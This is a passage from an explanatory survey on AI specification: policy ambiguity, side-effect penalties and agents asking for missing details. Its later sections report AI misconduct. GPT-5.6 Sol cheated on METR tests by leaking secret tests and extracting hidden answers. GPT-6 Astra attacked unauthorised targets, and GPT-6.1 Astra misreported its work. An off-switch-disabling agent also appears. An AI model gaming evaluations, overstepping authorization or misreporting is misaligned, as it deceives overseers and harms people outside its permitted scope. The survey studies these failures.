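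A 5–5 split among ten raters gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the same as entropy. A 9–1 split gives 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36, compared with 0.47 for entropy.

The second question shows when a policy does not address a case. Suppose a teacher bans AI for homework and a student uses it to quiz herself. The policy neither forbids this nor clearly permits it. If all ten raters answer no to both questions, *x* is 0.5 and the disagreement score is 1, even though they all agree that the policy does not address the case. The total score therefore does not distinguish a gap in a rule from a sharp dispute about its meaning. But splitting the formula into uncertainty within each rater and differences between raters lets a drafter tell whether to add a provision or clarify an existing one.

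For the test, the researchers wrote 20 university policies on free speech and took 20 cases from real campus controversies. Thirty Americans judged each policy, with equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents. They also had a language model play 30 people with different backgrounds and views. The two sets of scores ranked the policies in a moderately similar order, with a correlation of 0.48. The model's scores are good enough to suggest which rules need attention, but not to replace human raters, and the test covered only one subject.

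Asking a language model directly how ambiguous a policy was worked less well. In a second experiment, Dong and colleagues wrote some policies that sounded clear but would divide people, and others that sounded vague but would not. The model's direct ratings put them in almost the reverse of the right order. They designed the test to expose the weakness of direct ratings, so it doesn't show how often such ratings fail in practice. But it supports the engineers' habit of trying out a definition on real cases before relying on it.

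The researchers also tested the common belief that vague wording makes agreement easier. They used statements from online consultations about ride-hailing in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria, in which participants had voted on one another's proposals. The more ambiguous statements were no more likely to win support from both of the main opposing groups. In a British experiment with AI-written statements, people were less likely to agree strongly with the ambiguous ones and more likely to agree slightly or be neutral, while opposition changed little. For these tests, Dong and colleagues measured ambiguity only with simulated raters, and legislators negotiating a text may behave differently from the public. Still, a company that asks the public to help write a constitution shouldn't assume that vaguer principles will be more popular.

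### Questions that should stay open

Much of this research treats disagreement among judges as a fault to remove. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) object in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that some terms have several legitimate interpretations and that people should keep debating them. They call it "ambiguity collapse" when a language model picks one interpretation and bypasses that debate. They use "ambiguity" broadly, to include vagueness.

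In 2023, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts" and asked ChatGPT which ones did. The Bible is a borderline case, since some passages at least allude to sex. A librarian who noticed this might have asked what the law was for, but a list of yes and no answers doesn't show which books are borderline. Similarly, an employer who asks a model for the most "qualified" applicant may get a name without learning that the model gave more weight to experience than to the ability to work with others.

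People also settle unclear terms all the time, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues recognise, but they think language models are different for three reasons. Models are so cheap and convenient that one model's interpretation can spread widely. Users may treat a model's confident answer as final, when they would have argued with a colleague. And a court gives reasons that people can criticise and appeal against, whereas a model's choice usually has no such procedure.

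They criticise He and colleagues. When judges disagree in 85% of cases about what it means to benefit humanity, the critics see a moral question on which reasonable people differ. They argue that rewriting the rule until the judges agree could create a false consensus, which might even be worse than disagreement because nobody would notice that there had been a choice.

This is a good reason not to use agreement as the only measure of a rule. But the 85% figure is weaker evidence of moral disagreement than Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest, since many of the disputed conversations may have had little to do with humanity's benefit. Rewriting a rule can also make a choice more visible. If Anthropic published a rule against promoting torture, a critic could object that the model should actively oppose torture. It would be harder to object to an unwritten preference that the model had picked up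 in training.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful, and they suggest ways to keep other interpretations in view. A company that moderates online posts could have a model apply several paraphrases of the same policy and send a post to human reviewers if the verdicts differ. The reviewers could then revise the policy. This would be expensive on a large site. A company that checks a million posts a day and sends 1% to reviewers would need 10,000 human decisions daily. The method would also miss posts on which every paraphrase led to the same mistake.

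A chatbot can sometimes let its user decide what a vague term means. An American judge asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would prefer the model to set out the competing interpretations and leave the decision to the judge, who has to give public reasons for it. Leaving the decision to the user is harder when the vague term is in the model's own rules. If someone asks for instructions that might be dangerous, the model can explain both sides, but it still has to decide whether to give the instructions.

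## Objectives and task instructions for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a series of actions on its own, such as moving boxes around an office or editing a company's code. Even if its developer has written good general principles, somebody still has to give the agent an objective or instructions for each task, and people nearly always leave something out. Early researchers tried to cover the gaps with a single broad goal, "avoid negative side effects". More recent experiments test whether agents notice missing details and ask for them.

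### The vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the shortest path, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and it may not be feasible to list every possible disruption. The paper therefore suggests a general penalty for changing the environment.

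The obvious objection to telling an agent to avoid changing its environment is that every action changes something. Amodei and colleagues admitted that somebody would have to define "change", and that a spinning fan could count as either constant or constantly changing. They also noted that an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) adds that a robot would have to know the value of everything around it compared with the importance of its task.

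Some early definitions gave absurd results. One proposal penalised a robot for having too much influence over its surroundings, measured using information theory. By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes gives the robot only one bit of influence, because the robot can either press it or not. The robot might also smash a vase to reduce its penalty, since it could not smash the vase again later.

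### Counting what the robot can still do

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, splits the problem into two choices. The designer must choose a baseline situation to compare the robot's results with and a way to measure the difference. The paper measures it by how many situations the robot can no longer bring about.

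Suppose a room has two vases, each of which can be intact or broken. A robot that has broken nothing can still reach all four possible situations. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of them, so the penalty is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three, so the penalty is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. An older measure depended only on whether the robot could get back to the baseline, so it gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. The new measure is better, but in this simple version each extra broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before. The tenth adds only about 0.001, though its owner would presumably mind as much as the first vase's owner did.

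Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, instead measured how an action affects the robot's ability to achieve other goals. The designer supplies some of these goals, and the robot estimates how well it could achieve each one after acting and after doing nothing. Its score for an action is then:

score = task reward − λ × (total change in ability ÷ total ability after doing nothing)

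Changes in either direction count, and the designer chooses the weight λ. In this invented example, the robot earns 1 for taking the direct route, which breaks the vase, and 0.9 for taking the slower route around the vase.

| Ability to achieve another goal | Do nothing | Break the vase | Walk round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water the flowers in the vase | 4 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Sweep the floor | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
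| Sort the post | 3 | 3 | 2.9 |
| Total change | 0 | 5 | 0.4 |

The total ability after doing nothing is 10. With λ = 0.5, breaking the vase scores 1 − 0.5 × (5 ÷ 10) = 0.75, and walking round it scores 0.9 − 0.5 × (0.4 ÷ 10) = 0.88. The robot therefore walks round the vase, although nobody told it that vases matter.

### What the formula leaves open

The result depends on the weight. With λ = 0.1, breaking the vase scores 0.95 and walking round it about 0.90, so the robot breaks it. The robot switches to walking round at about 0.22, but the designer has no formula for finding that figure in advance. Too high a weight stops the robot from working at all. In tests by Turner and colleagues, agents with λ above 1 never finished a task that ended when they reached their destination, because finishing would have left them unable to do anything else. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with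 a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This works well in the example because, as the weight falls, walking round the vase becomes worthwhile long before breaking it does.

The choice of other goals matters too. If the designer leaves out the flowers, the total ability after doing nothing is 6, and breaking the vase changes it by only 1. With λ = 0.5, breaking the vase now scores about 0.92 and walking round it 0.88, so the robot breaks it. But Turner and colleagues did not need to select the goals carefully in their tests. Five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent a side effect in one environment, because damage that interferes with one goal usually interferes with many.

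Choosing a baseline is difficult. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer in a restaurant. If the baseline is how things were at the start, the robot has a reason to take the sushi away, because eating it is irreversible. If the baseline is how things would have been had the robot never acted, the robot no longer has that reason, but a different problem arises. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt has a reason to put it back on the belt afterwards, since the vase would have broken without the robot.

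Turner and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot then has to predict delayed effects, such as a vase falling off the belt three steps later. Amodei and colleagues point out that doing nothing can also cause harm, for example if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

With these choices, Turner and colleagues' method passed all five of their tests in small simulated grid worlds. Relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues' measure, passed three in the version they tested, and an agent with no penalty passed two. In one test, an agent could disable its off switch, and a penalty that counted only lost abilities did not discourage this because staying on preserves abilities. Turner and colleagues thought relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and their way of counting changes, so these details mattered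 more than the general idea.

The critics who said that nobody could define a side effect were therefore wrong about small simulated worlds. But the formula doesn't determine which effects are bad. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, and Krakovna and colleagues rely on a large reward for the omelette to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs. Somebody still has to judge how much an omelette is worth compared with a vase, which is much of what the word "negative" left undefined.

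### From vases to deleted files

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) was devoted to the difficulties. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) took up Turner and colleagues' method as part of a broader concern with AI systems that gain too much power.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty for language-model agents. It replaces the other goals with several overseers, such as smaller models, which score each proposed action against a cautious alternative. The penalty's weight also adjusts automatically. If the user will accept a bad outcome in 5% of cases, the weight rises 19 times as much after a bad outcome as it falls after a good one. This gives the designer a sensible way to set the weight, but someone now has to define a bad outcome.

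Much of the newer work on coding agents looks for particular kinds of damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for a case where an agent completes an innocent task but also does damage, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. The damage is easy to miss because the task succeeded. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which measures actions outside the scope of a task, cites reports of agents that destroyed company records. A short list of harms leaves some out, as Amodei and colleagues would have predicted. But testers can check for the listed harms more easily on a computer than in an office, because they can compare the files before and after.

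### Instructions with a detail missing

A user who tells an agent to "list the top customers" may mean those who spend the most or those who order most often. The request is underspecified, and one more phrase would fix it. People often leave out such details. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study in which people were given full instructions to relay through a chat window and relayed everything only 34% of the time.

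To measure the effect in *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from three existing tests of AI agents and removed one or two details from each, producing 285 incomplete versions. They ran every version three times and counted it as solved if the agent succeeded at least once. They then repeated the test with a tool that let the agent question a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing details. The table gives the results for 100 tasks that involved using software tools.

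| Model | Full instructions | Detail missing | Detail missing, agent can ask | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The drop is large partly because of how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They picked ones that leading models could solve with full instructions, and agents had failed half of the incomplete versions in every earlier trial. The figures therefore don't measure how much an ordinary careless request lowers performance. They are better evidence about the effect of asking questions, which recovered much of the loss but not all.

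On programming tasks, the models differed much more in how often they asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its score rose from 69% without help to 91% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs, and its score stayed at 79%.

Pu and colleagues sometimes replaced a detail with a loose phrase, such as "the file" or "an appropriate color", instead of deleting it. The loose phrase could be harder for the agent to handle than the deletion, because the agent often made a confident wrong guess, whereas an obvious gap might prompt it to ask. A user who doesn't know which colour she wants may do better to leave the colour out than to write "appropriate".

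Agents that search the web and write reports have similar trouble. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found that many answers got worse when the question was missing one key detail, especially a limit on its scope or a clear technical term. Leaving out the user's preferences did less harm. The citations remained about as accurate, so a reader who checked them could easily miss that the report answered a slightly different question.

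### Whether models notice the gap

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell when information is missing. They had a language model write a shorter, less detailed version of each of 500 software bug reports. Agents then received either the full report or the short one and could ask questions. An ideal agent would ask only about the short reports, and one that never asked would make the right choice half the time.

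Without encouragement, the models hardly ever asked questions. Claude Sonnet 4 made the right choice 74% of the time when the instructions only mentioned that it could ask, and 89% when they stressed that questions were critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instructions. Llama 3.1 70B asked too often; with moderate encouragement, it asked questions about 95% of the reports that were already complete. These models are now old, but the variation in Pu and colleagues' newer results suggests that the problem persists.

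*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes the problem mainly to training, since developers train models more to answer questions than to judge when to ask them. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) say in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that telling a model to ask is not enough, because it then asks about everything or asks vague questions that don't recover the missing detail. They reward models during training for asking questions whose answers make the correct solution more likely.

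When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask the user questions, results improved for every model. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four, but they obtained a similar amount of information. The simulated user always replied, and the researchers acknowledge that real people may be less cooperative.

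Questions also take up the user's time. In one version of a test, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, and it asked 266 questions. In another, they told it that the user was a busy executive, and it asked 124. The second version still produced about two-thirds of the improvement seen in the first, which means many of the extra questions added little.

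Users could instead write fuller instructions. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reports average gains of 15% to 82% when users followed guidelines on what to include for a particular kind of task. But *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that putting every requirement into one prompt made performance worse because the models struggled to follow them all. It also found that models often guess unstated requirements correctly, though inconsistently.

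### Three results from one test

Instructions can also leave open which methods an agent may use, and evaluators then have to decide how to treat forbidden ones. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is not how long the model can keep running.

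The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR defined cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

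| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The same set of runs can give very different results depending on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on three and fails four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% (3 of 7) if those runs are excluded, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last method gives a rate above half, so only it would put the time horizon beyond tasks of that length. The actual test tasks took people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so an estimate of 270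 hours extends far past the longest of them.

The examples METR published are clear cases of cheating, so a sharper definition would not have changed how METR classified them. The three figures differ because "completing a task" can mean getting the right output or getting it by permitted means. An employer who wants honest work should prefer the lowest figure. That figure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. The highest figure probably overstates its ability, since finding a hidden answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out.

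METR thinks the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might reduce cheating. It did not consider any of the three figures robust, but it could still conclude from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far more capable than its competitors and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

### "Authorized scope"

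Three months later, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also gave users less accurate accounts of what it had done than its predecessor did.

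Press accounts illustrate "scope" with examples of the model's behavior. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a project without asking the user's permission and used external tools when that was unsafe. The model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means giving up when a task gets difficult. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

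Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to get her website working by morning. Her request clearly allows restarting the server and clearly doesn't allow deleting customer records to free up space, but renting a larger server for $40 is a borderline case. She could have set a budget, but she could not have foreseen every such decision. If the agent has to ask about anything she didn't mention, the website may still be down when she wakes up because the agent is waiting for her answer.

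A stricter approach is to list what the agent may do and forbid everything else. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulated cybersecurity exercises in which the UK government's AI Security Institute gave such a list to GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model. The model sometimes attacked simulated targets that were not on the list. In some cases it reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

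The second excuse contradicts the instructions, which prohibited everything unlisted. A more precise definition would not have helped, because the model had already classified the action correctly. Across the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. OpenAI's usual safeguards were switched off, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

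Developers can also enforce a scope by limiting what an agent can do. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents overstep their boundaries, for example by corrupting unrelated files or abusing system privileges. It concludes that the remedy has to involve the actions available to the agent. Its tool cut misbehaviour by up to 52% without making the agents worse at their tasks, but even at best almost half of the misbehaviour remained. Such limits work best for boundaries that a computer can check, such as a folder or a network address, though an agent confined to one folder can still delete the wrong file in it.
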